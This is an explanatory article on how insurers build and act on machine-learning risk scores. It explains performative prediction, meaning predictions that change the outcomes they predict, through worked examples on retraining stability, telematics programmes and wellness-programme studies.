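# When insurers act on AI risk predictions that change the outcomes they predict

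## How insurers predict risk and what they do with the prediction

In an insurance contract, a customer pays a known sum, the premium, and the insurer promises compensation if a specified loss occurs. The insurer has to set the premium before anyone knows whether the loss will happen, so it has to predict losses. Actuaries, who make these predictions, long relied on tables and fairly simple statistics. Insurers now also run machine-learning models on driving data, aerial photographs and medical records to produce risk scores, which estimate how likely or how costly a person's or property's future insured loss is.

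Insurers act on these scores by raising a premium, telling a homeowner to cut back a tree, or ending a policy, and each of these actions can change the loss that the model predicted. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts because someone acts on it.

### Expected loss, pooling and loading

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers, each with a 5% chance of one accident in the coming year that costs the insurer $4,000. The expected loss per driver is 0.05 × $4,000, or $200. Each driver will actually cost either nothing or $4,000, but the average becomes useful to the insurer through pooling, the combining of many separate risks in one fund. The insurer expects 50 claims from the pool. If the accidents are independent, the number of claims differs from 50 by more than seven in only about one year in three, so the average cost per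 driver usually falls between $172 and $228. With 100,000 drivers, the same calculation gives a range of about $197 to $203.

Pooling smooths out losses that are independent of each other. A hailstorm damages thousands of roofs in one afternoon, and adding more homes in the same city to the pool doesn't smooth out that loss. The open actuarial textbook chapter *Premium Foundations* describes how actuaries usually handle this. They remove catastrophe losses from the recent claims record, which typically covers three to seven years, and add an allowance for the long-run average cost of catastrophes, often from a specialist's model.

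The premium must also pay for staff, commissions and a return to whoever supplied the insurer's capital. The part of the premium above the expected loss is the loading. In its simplest form the textbook's equation is:

premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

Suppose fixed expenses are $25 a driver, commissions and premium taxes take 20% of each premium, and the insurer wants 5% as profit. The premium is then $225 ÷ 0.75, or $300, of which $100 is loading.

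Now suppose the insurer discovers that the 1,000 drivers fall into two groups, 800 with a 4% chance of a claim and 200 with a 9% chance. It can put each group in its own risk class. Members of a risk class have similar expected losses and pay the same price.

| Class | Drivers | Chance of a claim | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1,000 | 5% | $200 | $300 |
| Lower risk | 800 | 4% | $160 | $247 |
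| Higher risk | 200 | 9% | $360 | $513 |

The insurer collects the same $300,000 either way, and nobody's driving has changed. Lower-risk drivers each save $53, and higher-risk drivers each pay $213 more. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover an applicant, in which risk class and on what terms. Many insurers have a standard class of applicants whom they treat as ordinary risks and charge the same price. Underwriters spend much of their effort deciding who falls outside it.

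Customers respond to insurance too. Moral hazard is the change in how carefully people act or how much they spend because they are insured. Adverse selection is the tendency of people at higher risk to buy more cover at a given price. This raises the insurer's average cost and can, in bad cases, make a market break down.

### How a risk score is built

An actuary building a score starts with records of past policies, which show what the insurer knew at the outset (age, type of car, postcode) and the claims that followed. The textbook chapter *Risk Classification* shows the simplest case with an invented health portfolio of 9,550 people. Smokers averaged 0.0926 doctor visits a year and non-smokers 0.0746, so smokers went 24% more often. An insurer that ignored smoking would predict 0.0792 visits for everybody.

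With a single factor the actuary could stop at two averages. With twenty, most combinations contain too few people for an average to mean much, and the actuary fits a regression instead. The standard one for counting claims is Poisson regression:

expected claims = time insured × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the policyholder and each β is a weight estimated from past claims. Because of the exponential, each factor multiplies a base rate; being a smoker, for example, multiplies expected visits by 1.24. The formula includes time insured because a person covered for three months has a quarter as much time to make a claim as a person covered for a year. A second model predicts the average cost of a claim, which is multiplied by the expected number of claims to give the expected loss.

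Insurers can use a factor in this procedure even if it doesn't cause the loss. In 2023, the Actuarial Standards Board, which sets professional standards for US actuaries, proposed a revision of its standard on risk classification. In the draft, the Board asked for a rational explanation of the link between a characteristic and the risk, but added that the actuary "is not required to demonstrate a causal relationship". This rule is reasonable for setting prices but a poor basis for prevention, because a factor can predict claims very well even if changing it would not affect them.

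Scores also go out of date as repair costs rise, roads and habits change, and new claims arrive. In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) write that insurers must retrain their models often because general insurance contracts are short. They study periodic retraining, in which the actuary keeps the same type of model, adds the new claims to the old, and estimates everything again from scratch. They warn that the new model can differ considerably from the old one, both in its predictions and in how it reaches them, so a customer's price may change for reasons that have little to do with the customer.

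The new claims come from people the insurer chose to cover, at prices the previous model helped set. The insurer had warned some of them to fix their roofs. It has no claims data on applicants it turned away.

### What machine learning has changed

Gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, often predicts claims more accurately than traditional regressions and sorts customers more finely, but its workings are much harder to inspect. *Testimony of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025), from the body that represents US state regulators, reports that about 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers said they were using AI or planning to. These figures come from surveys between 2022 and 2025 and cover everything from marketing to fraud detection, so they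 are little help in estimating how many prices or refusals depend on a machine-learned score.

The newer change is in the data insurers use, and roofs are the best-documented case. Rupawala and Zawacki (2025), analysts at S&P Global Market Intelligence, found in insurers' regulatory filings that some Allstate subsidiaries use aerial images to score a house's roof condition and percentage of tree overhang. Regulators in Indiana objected that an owner might lose out merely because trees hid the roof from the camera. *In Texas, insurers are watching your home from above* (McGlinchy, 2025) reports that Nationwide, another large insurer, told an Austin homeowner in 2023 that it would not renew their policy because the roof was in poor condition. According to the article, the roof was a year old, and Nationwide later admitted that an underwriter had looked at the wrong aerial report.

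Some of the data insurers use comes from cars. For some years insurers have offered discounts to drivers who let a phone app or a plug-in device record their speed and braking, which is called telematics or usage-based insurance. Data can also reach insurers without the driver's knowledge. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that General Motors had collected and sold location and driving data from millions of vehicles without proper notice or consent. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) explained that data brokers could then sell the records to car insurers, which could charge more to drivers they considered riskier. The FTC's final order, from January 2026, bars the company for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies. The FTC told people who had commented on the case that drivers may still send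 their own data straight to an insurer for a discount.

For years, life insurance underwriters have used models that estimate the risk of death or illness from medical data. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI and life insurance* lists prescription histories and medical claims among the sources insurers have gained over the past decade. Stanford University is offering to license a model that predicts a person's remaining months of life from electronic health records, with life underwriting as one intended use. The licensing notice is an advertisement and doesn't show that any insurer has bought the model.

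Foundation models may matter more than any one of these data sources. Developers train them on very broad data, and others then reuse them for many tasks, as with the language models behind chatbots. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) reviews what they could do for insurers. It starts from the problem that insurers already hold millions of claim notes, photographs and sensor readings, but building a separate model for each source is expensive, and most insurers have too few claims to train one. A foundation model already has the general skills, so the insurer needs its own claims only to connect what the model extracts to losses.

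The extraction takes two main forms. The model can fill in a named field, such as the age of a roof, or it can turn the whole photograph or note into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar items. The actuary can then put those numbers into an ordinary pricing regression. In a 2024 study, Blier-Wong and co-authors did this with street-view pictures of homes and predicted claims for water damage and sewer backup better than without the pictures. An embedding can also contain information the insurer didn't ask for. A photograph taken to assess a roof can also show the car in the drive, so a pricing model that uses the embedding may pick up the owner's income.

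The gains are less clear for the plain tables of customer data that most pricing still uses. *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* (Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2026) tested TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, on French and Belgian motor insurance. TabPFN was competitive at predicting the size of claims, but the old regression still did best at predicting their frequency, partly because TabPFN has no proper way to account for how long each person was insured. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 European insurers that answered the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, already use generative AI, but most have got no further than a proof of concept.

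### Price, intervention and refusal

An insurer can use a risk score in three ways. It can change the price. It can intervene to try to prevent the loss or limit its cost, for example with a leak detector that prompts a repair, a demand to mend a roof, or a nurse's call to a patient. Or it can refuse an applicant or end an existing customer's cover. Blier-Wong points out that better information does not determine which of these an insurer does. An insurer whose model identifies deteriorating roofs could choose to support a repair programme, raise the premium or withdraw cover.

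The law and the length of the contract limit that choice differently for each kind of insurance. Motor and home policies usually last a year, though car policies in the United States often last six months. At each renewal, the insurer may decline the customer or set a new premium unless the law forbids it, as the textbook chapter *Loss Data and Insurance Activities* describes. The insurer can therefore choose among all three acts repeatedly for the same customer. Motor insurers act mostly through price, which they adjust to the driver's own claims, commonly those of the last three years. Refusing a customer is harsher in motor insurance than in most other kinds because almost every country requires drivers to have insurance.

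Home insurers in the United States rely more visibly on ending cover. The rate at which Texas insurers declined to renew home policies almost doubled between 2020 and 2023. Worsening weather accounts for some of that increase, and nobody has measured how much aerial images contributed. State rules mostly govern how insurers end cover. Massachusetts requires 45 days' written notice with specific reasons, according to the state's guide *The truth about your roof*. Connecticut requires 60 days' notice, and its regulator has told insurers that they need evidence of real deterioration that makes a claim more likely, and that discoloured or streaked shingles in an aerial image are not enough, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Consumer Advisory* (2026).

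A whole-life insurance policy bought at 25 by someone who dies at 100 lasts 75 years. The insurer typically examines the applicant's health once, at the start, and afterwards cannot raise their premium or end their cover because they have fallen ill. Critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses one of a list of serious diseases, works in much the same way, although on some policies the insurer may revise premiums for a whole group of customers. In both, the risk score matters when the customer applies, and a mistake at that point can last for decades. Genetic predictions, such as polygenic indexes that add up many small inherited effects, would also have the most effect here.

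In countries that forbid health insurers to set prices or refuse applicants on medical grounds, insurers are left mainly with intervening in patients' care and claims. Under the US Affordable Care Act, insurers selling individual and small-group plans must accept every applicant, and may vary the premium only by age, tobacco use, place, family size and the plan itself. US health insurers can still decide whether to approve a treatment before they pay for it (prior authorisation) and review whether care is necessary (utilisation management). The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) lists utilisation management among the current uses of AI. A patient with a high risk score may get extra help, or have their bills checked more closely.

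In practice the three acts overlap. McGlinchy reports that in January 2025 the insurer Travelers wrote to a homeowner in Austin whom it had covered for more than ten years. Two aerial photographs showed trees too close to her roof, and the company would not renew her policy unless she trimmed them within two months. It is unclear whether a person or a program first flagged the trees. The threat to end her cover worked as an intervention. She paid a landscaping firm $3,000, sent pictures of the cut branches, and got her renewal a few days before the policy ran out.

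Suppose the next big storm leaves that roof intact. The claims record will show a house that someone judged dangerous but that had no loss. An actuary who retrains a model on that record cannot tell whether the trees were never much of a threat or whether cutting them saved the roof. If Travelers had dropped her, it would have no record of how the house fared.

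## What performative prediction means

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, as may have happened with Travelers and the Austin roof. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem a name and a mathematical framework. Its leading example is a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the chance of default.

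The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling, because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. A prediction is self-defeating when acting on it makes the outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A hospital that expects a discharged patient to return within weeks can arrange follow-up care that keeps them well, which makes the prediction self-defeating. The prediction is self-fulfilling if a medical team expects a patient to die and withdraws life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

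In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon. A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, gives a simple version of the answer. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. Plotted in a square, R is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, where R(p) = p, and the prediction at that point comes true even after everyone has reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani also distinguished public predictions from private ones, which do not affect the outcome. A risk score that an insurer computes but never uses or shares is private in this sense.

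Sociologists studied the subject separately. Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, and Donald MacKenzie later studied how financial models changed the markets they described. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language. A performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an action instead of describing one.

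### The distribution map, stability and optimality

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a fixed process generates the data and that using a model doesn't change that process. The analyst picks the model with the smallest average error on the data. Perdomo and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed process. In their setup, θ denotes a model's parameters, such as the weights in a pricing regression. The distribution map, D, takes θ and returns D(θ), the population of records that results when someone uses model θ to make decisions. Each record contains a person's characteristics and what happened to them. If an insurer switched to a different pricing model, it would receive somewhat different claims, and D describes that difference.

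The analyst also needs a penalty for wrong predictions, often the square of the error. (The technical name is a loss function, which has nothing to do with insured losses.) Write Error(θ, D(φ)) for the average penalty of model θ on the records that come from using model φ. The performative risk of a model is its average penalty on the records it brings about itself:

performative risk of θ = Error(θ, D(θ))

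The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. It is hard to find, because an analyst has to compare every model on the records that model would produce, and most of those records don't exist. A performatively stable model meets a weaker test. It is already the best fit to the data produced by using it, so no other θ′ has a smaller Error(θ′, D(θ)). Retraining means repeating one step:

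next θ = the θ′ that minimises Error(θ′, D(current θ))

Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so stability is easy to check. The analyst collects records while the model is in use, refits the model on them, and sees whether it changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while a stable model is in use never contradict it, even if a better one exists.

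Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a label x, either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is

½ + μx + εθx

Here μ is the real link between label and result, and ε is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, so θ measures how much the prediction depends on the label. If someone refits the model on tosses made while θ was in use, the best-fitting value is μ + εθ. A model is stable when refitting leaves θ unchanged, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε).

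To find the optimal model, split the average squared error into two parts. One is the unavoidable randomness of the toss, and the other is the square of the gap between the predicted and the true chance:

[¼ − (μ + εθ)²] + (μ + εθ − θ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), provided that ε is below ½ and the answer is in the allowed range.

For μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, consider only tosses labelled +1. A model fitted before any feedback predicts a 70% chance of heads. Using it raises the true rate to 74%. Refitting the model to 74% raises the true rate to 74.8%, and repeated refitting brings both the prediction and the true rate to 75%. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, and the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time. Its prediction is off by almost seven points, yet its average squared error is 0.1833, against 0.1875 for the stable model. The exaggerated prediction makes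 the coin slightly less random, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

Here ε is a general measure of sensitivity. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the distribution of records moves by at most ε, measured by the "earth mover's distance", the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into another. The constant γ measures how sharply the penalty curves upward around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change when a record or a parameter changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. If that factor is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. Weak feedback also keeps stable and optimal models close together, within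 a distance proportional to ε/γ.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In an insurance version of one of their counterexamples, an insurer repairs every roof that it scores at 0.5 or above, a repair always prevents the loss, and every unrepaired roof fails. With no repairs, all the roofs fail, so the next model scores them at 1. The insurer then repairs them all and none fail, so the model after that scores them at 0. The insurer stops repairing, and the cycle starts again. No score is stable because the insurer's response changes abruptly at the 0.5 cutoff.

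Cutoffs are common, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites the example of public schools in Wisconsin. Students there get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and the likelihood of graduating jumps at that threshold. Earlier stability guarantees excluded such cases. Farina and Perdomo proved that a decision-maker can reach stability under any distribution map by retraining on all the accumulated data and then picking at random among the models produced along the way. On average, no single model would have done better on the data this mixture generates. In the roof example, pooling the years stops the large swings. The score gradually approaches 0.5, and the insurer repairs the roofs in alternate years.

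Insurers already do half of this, since the periodic retraining that Côté and Côté describe also adds new claims to old ones. Choosing among models at random is harder to imagine in practice, because few regulators would welcome a rating plan that sets a customer's price at random. The guarantee also tightens roughly in proportion to the number of models deployed, so it suits a website that updates hourly much better than an insurer that reprices once a year.

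Requiring a single model makes the problem hard again. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable model is "PPAD-hard" once feedback is even slightly stronger than the threshold above. Nobody knows a fast general method for problems in this class, which includes finding equilibria in games.

Almost all of this work is theoretical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Such a record would cover only the models someone had tried, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Researchers instead write the map as a formula or add an assumed reaction to a real dataset. The basic framework also leaves out how long people take to react. Traffic adjusts to a navigation app within hours, but borrowers may take years to learn how a lender scores them. An insurer that refits its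 model every year may be fitting it to customers who are still adjusting to the last one.

### An invented driver

The following example is invented, but it has the simplest kind of feedback an insurer could face. Take a class of drivers with identical records. If the insurer gives them the average score of 0.05 and prices them accordingly, each has a 0.10 chance of a claim in the year. If it scores and prices them at f, the chance becomes

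0.10 + e(f − 0.05)

The number e is the strength of the feedback. It is positive if high prices lead to more claims, perhaps because drivers put off buying new tyres to afford the premium, and negative if high prices make them drive more carefully. The insurer knows nothing about e, and each year it sets the score equal to last year's claim rate.

| Year | Score if high prices worsen the risk (e = 0.2) | Score if high prices induce care (e = −0.3) |
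|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 3 | 0.1100 | 0.0850 |
| 4 | 0.1120 | 0.0895 |
| 5 | 0.1124 | 0.0882 |
| Settles at | 0.1125 | 0.0885 |

With $4,000 claims and the expenses assumed earlier, the premium rises from $300 to about $633 where prices do harm and to about $505 where they lead drivers to take more care. Pricing by the score causes 1.25 extra claims a year per 100 drivers in the first case and prevents about 1.15 in the second.

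The insurer observes only one of these worlds, and in either one its final score is accurate. Drivers scored at 0.1125 make claims at a rate of 0.1125. The same would be true of drivers whose risk had always been 0.1125 and did not depend on their premiums. So an insurer cannot tell from an accuracy check whether its prices raise risk, lower it or have no effect. Some medical models also stay accurate while the decisions they prompt harm patients. To learn how its prices affect risk, the insurer needs the driver's counterfactual risk, which is the expected loss under a given premium, whether or not the insurer charges that premium.

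Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a much more general version. No matter how people react to predictions, an algorithm can efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes, both overall and within a great many subgroups. Perdomo also constructed a case in which such predictions explain none of the variation between people and have the highest performative risk possible. Someone looking only at the data would conclude that the model had no influence and was "just a great predictor".

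The scores leading up to the final one are more informative than the final score itself. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied feedback of the same linear form as the driver example and proved that its strength, e, can be calculated from three successive models. In the harmful world, the scores 0.10, 0.11 and 0.112 rise by 0.010 and then 0.002, so e = 0.002/0.010 = 0.2. In the careful world, the scores change by −0.015 and then 0.0045, so e = −0.3.

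However, Hardt shows that the method fails if the world is also changing for other reasons. For example, a new road layout that raised claim rates from 0.10 to 0.11 and then to 0.112 would look exactly like harmful pricing. Chance is also a problem because, in a class of 10,000 such drivers, it typically moves the yearly claim rate by about 0.003, more than the 0.002 step the calculation relies on.

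Hardt also proved that retraining in this linear setting settles if and only if the feedback strength e lies between −1 and 1. With e = 1.5, the driver's score would go 0.05, 0.10, 0.175, 0.29 and keep rising. With e = −1.2, it would swing up and down by more each year. An analyst can make retraining settle under strong feedback by adding a penalty on large scores. With a penalty weight of 1, the e = 1.5 case settles at a score of 0.05. But drivers with that score make claims at a rate of 0.10, so the insurer charges for half the claims it pays. Hardt notes that the penalty preserves the ranking of scores but changes their levels. The ranking may be enough for a website choosing which video to show first, but an insurer needs the level to set a premium.

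Even the ranking is reliable only if everybody reacts in the same way. The two columns of the table could also describe two drivers with the same insurer who are equally risky at the average price. One reacts to a surcharge by cutting back on maintenance, and the other by slowing down. Their scores then differ, although both are accurate, and it is not obvious which price would be fair to either driver.

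### Learning and steering

A model can achieve a low performative risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model θ with the model φ that is in use now:

Error(θ, D(θ)) = Error(θ, D(φ)) + [Error(θ, D(θ)) − Error(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is the new model's error under current conditions, and making it small is learning in the usual machine learning sense. The bracket is the change in error from moving people to a new situation, and steering means making that change negative.

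For the invented driver, the stable and optimal scores can be far apart. Suppose high prices worsen the risk and the score has settled at 0.1125. The average squared error is about 0.100, and no other score does better on current claims. If the insurer scored these drivers at zero, the error on current claims would rise to 0.1125, but the lower premium would then bring both the claim rate and the error down to 0.09. The steering term, −0.0225, more than makes up for the poorer fit, and zero is the performatively optimal score. If high prices instead induce care, the optimal score is about 0.166, nearly twice the stable one. At the optimal score, drivers make claims at a rate of only 0.065, and the error is 0.071, compared with 0.081 at the stable score.

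Both of these scores are badly wrong, yet both have lower error than the accurate score, because rare claims are easier to predict. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, worked out the general case for yes-or-no outcomes with linear feedback. When outcomes move in the same direction as predictions, minimising performative risk pushes both towards the extremes, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. No insurer would use the zero score, because it would collect a premium of about $33 to cover $360 of expected claims. An insurer might be happier with the score of 0.166, which brings in about $917 in premiums against $261 of expected claims.

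How far an insurer can steer outcomes depends on its power over its customers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call their measure of this performative power. Each action open to a firm would move people's data some average distance from where they are now, and the firm's performative power is the largest such average. Suppose the insurer could legally score the harmed drivers anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. Starting from 0.1125, it could change the score by at most 0.0625 and the claim rate by at most 0.2 × 0.0625, or 0.0125, which is its performative power over their claims.

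A firm with no performative power can learn to predict how people behave but cannot change it. In the simple market models that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase power, and competition between just two firms with identical services reduces it to zero, because customers can leave a firm that treats them badly. Car insurance fits that last result imperfectly. Drivers can switch insurers, but they cannot legally drive without insurance, and they may face the same surcharge elsewhere if several insurers buy the same driving data. When all insurers use similar scores, together they can change how people behave even if no single insurer could.

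### Moral hazard, selection, gaming and drift

Moral hazard comes from being insured at all, so it would exist even if an insurer predicted nothing and charged everybody the same. Performative prediction requires a score and somebody who acts on it. In practice the two often interact. If a higher premium makes a careless driver careful again, as telematics insurers hope their discounts will, then acting on the score has reduced moral hazard.

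Adverse selection changes who is in the pool. Take the earlier example of 800 drivers with a 4% chance of a claim and 200 with a 9% chance, all paying $300. If half of the lower-risk drivers leave for a cheaper insurer, the remaining 600 make claims at a rate of 5.7% instead of 5%, though nobody drives any differently. Perdomo and colleagues' framework counts this as a performative effect, because D(θ) covers any change in the records that follows from using a model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a narrower case called outcome performativity, in which people's characteristics stay the same and a prediction changes what happens to them. An insurer that sees only its own claims will find it hard to tell a change in who is insured from a change in how safe those customers are, because a higher premium can raise the claim rate through either or both.

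Gaming changes a person's data without changing their risk. A driver who turns off the insurer's phone app before a late-night trip gets a better record but is no safer. Researchers call this strategic classification, and in their standard model people change their characteristics as long as the better score is worth more than the effort. Perdomo and colleagues showed that it is a special case of performative prediction. Gaming is also an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Performative prediction also covers cases in which nobody manipulates anything. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a navigation app will jam a quiet road by sending everyone down it. A driver who skips a brake service to pay the premium isn't gaming the system either.

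Claims also change for reasons unrelated to any model, such as more expensive spare parts or a wet winter. Real data mixes this ordinary drift with the model's own effects. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) assume that a share of each period's records responds to the model and the rest follows outside conditions. The outside share makes retraining more stable. If half of the records never respond to the model, their guarantee for retraining holds under feedback up to twice as strong. But the best model now changes from one period to the next. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra error from retraining on the latest data is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well when repair costs rise slowly, but it can do badly when storms or prices jump from year to year.

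## Prices that change behaviour

Insurers that record driving expect people to drive better and make fewer claims if good driving can earn them a lower premium. A typical telematics programme records a driver for three to six months and turns speeding, hard braking and similar habits into scores, which the insurer uses to set the next premium. Every major US car insurer now runs such a programme and one driver in four opts in, according to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026).

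Ordinary car insurance gives drivers a much weaker reason to take care than a telematics score, which makes every trip count towards the premium. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) describes an insurer that raised premiums by 10% to 50% at renewal after a recent claim. But its average customer made a liability claim, for harm to somebody else, only about once in ten years, so most careless trips did not raise the driver's premium.

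### Improving the risk or only the record

Drivers can improve their scores by driving more safely or by gaming the system. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* that hard braking predicts crashes partly because it is a sign of other dangerous habits, such as tailgating. A driver can brake hard less often by leaving a longer gap to the car ahead, which lowers the risk. Driving through a light that is turning red instead of braking hard also improves the score, but it raises the risk. Drivers could also hide bad trips, for example by turning off the app before driving late at night. The safety tips that Ebert and colleagues texted to drivers in their trial included a reminder to slam on the brakes if that would prevent a crash.

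The earlier example of 800 lower-risk and 200 higher-risk drivers shows who pays for gaming. Suppose the insurer now offers the lower premium to anyone whose app record looks like a lower-risk driver's, and after a year resets its prices to match the claims.

| What the 200 higher-risk drivers do | Claims a year | Premium after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | $247 for the 800, $513 for the 200 |
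| All drive as safely as the others | 40 | $247 for everyone |
| Half drive safely, half hide their bad trips | 45 | $273 for everyone |
| All hide their bad trips | 50 | $300 for everyone |

If all 200 hide their bad trips, the insurer goes back to charging everyone the same price, and the 800 careful drivers lose their discount.

Drivers can hide some claims, though claims are harder to hide than trips. Someone who fears a surcharge can pay to fix a dented bumper and never report it. Jin and Vasserman counted only liability claims, partly because reporting a single-car accident is almost entirely up to the driver. They also found customers who had kept the monitoring device plugged in for enough days to get a score but had not driven at all. Those customers scored zero on a scale where lower is better. Ebert and colleagues at first paid people $15 just for installing their app. After some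 people opened several accounts, the researchers paid only those who had made at least four trips as a driver in the first week.

### Safer drivers joining, and drivers becoming safer

Jin and Vasserman's study is the best evidence on actual claims. They had records of more than a million customers of one large US car insurer, in 22 states, from 2012 to 2016. The insurer invited new customers to plug a monitoring device into their car during their first six-month policy. It told them that the device would track mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but not exactly how these would affect the price. Those who agreed got an immediate discount averaging 4.6%, and a renewal price that depended on their score. At renewal, the average monitored driver paid about 7% less than they would have without the programme. Only about 10% to 20% of customers completed the programme.

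Customers who agreed to have a device record their driving made fewer claims than those who declined. Careful drivers may have been more likely to volunteer, or people may have driven more carefully while the device was recording them. To separate these explanations, Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during monitoring with their claims after the device was removed at the end of the first policy. They then subtracted the change among unmonitored customers over the same periods.

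Monitored drivers made 0.009 fewer claims per six months with the device in than with it out, or 23% fewer. The average driver who finished in the first period had the device in for only 142 days, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would have cut claims by 29.5%. During the first policy, monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims than similar unmonitored ones. The change in driving accounts for 64% of that gap (0.009 ÷ 0.014), and the rest comes from safer drivers choosing to be monitored.

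The improvement ended when the device was removed. Claims rose, and in later periods they moved in parallel with those of unmonitored customers. Although people had earned their scores while driving more carefully than usual, the scores still ranked their ordinary driving correctly. In the first policy after monitoring, drivers with the best scores made 60% fewer claims than people who had declined monitoring, and drivers with the worst scores made 40% more. But an insurer that set renewal premiums from claims made under full monitoring would have undercharged the monitored drivers by almost 30%.

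The study was not a randomised trial. It had no claims from before customers joined, so Jin and Vasserman inferred the fall in risk during monitoring from the rise after monitoring ended. They also could not separate the effect of the discount from the effect of drivers knowing they were being recorded. They expect the effect would be smaller among people who declined monitoring, who may be less able to change. About 27% of those who started did not finish. Nearly all of them quit in the first two months, when the insurer was telling them what discount to expect and they could leave without penalty. Counting them as monitored did not make the estimated effect smaller.

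The insurer did not raise its base prices as safe drivers took monitoring discounts, mainly because some state regulators disliked any increase. In theory, once safe drivers accept monitoring, the remaining drivers are riskier, so the insurer raises their price. The safest of them then sign up, and the cycle repeats until nearly everyone is monitored. Jin and Vasserman's economic model suggests that even an insurer free to maximise profit would have raised unmonitored drivers' premiums by only 2.7%, since they could go to a rival. In the model, the average driver dislikes monitoring enough to need a gain of $93 before accepting it.

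This result may not apply to unmonitored drivers today, because refusing monitoring is a different decision when every large insurer offers it. One industry estimate put monitoring at under 4% of the market in 2014, and until late 2016 this insurer was the only one offering it in the three states Jin and Vasserman used for their model.

The model also suggests that most of the programme's benefit came from safer driving rather than from more accurate measurement of risk. Adding up the effects on customers, the insurer and its rivals, Jin and Vasserman put the gain at about $13 per driver per year. If they assume that nobody drives more safely while monitored, the gain falls to under $5.

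### Workplace wellness programmes

Anyone who simply compared volunteers with everyone else would have attributed the whole gap in claims to the insurer's device. Researchers made this mistake for years with workplace wellness programmes, in which employers offer health screening, advice and classes, often with a cash reward or cheaper health insurance for taking part. Many studies compared employees who joined with those who didn't and reported large savings.

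*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) tested a wellness programme at the University of Illinois by randomly choosing which of nearly 5,000 employees could take part. In the year before the programme began, the people who later joined had lower medical spending and healthier habits than those who did not. After more than two years, the programme had increased health screening but had no significant effect on medical spending, productivity, other health behaviours or self-reported health. The results were precise enough to rule out 84% of earlier estimates of the effect on spending and absence from work. Jones, Molitor and Reif point out that an employer could still save money if such a programme helps it attract and keep healthier staff. An insurer could likewise gain from a behavioural discount that attracts and keeps healthier customers, even if the discount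 makes nobody healthier.

*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) reports a larger trial at a US warehouse retailer with about 33,000 employees at 160 sites. The trial introduced a wellness programme at 20 randomly chosen sites. After 18 months, the share of employees who said they exercised regularly was 8.3 percentage points higher at those sites than at the others, and the share who said they were managing their weight was 13.6 points higher. Clinical measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol did not differ significantly, and neither did health spending or absence. The new habits may have been too slight or too recent to affect the clinical measures, or employees may mainly have learned which answers were expected on the questionnaire. A follow-up at three years found a similar pattern.

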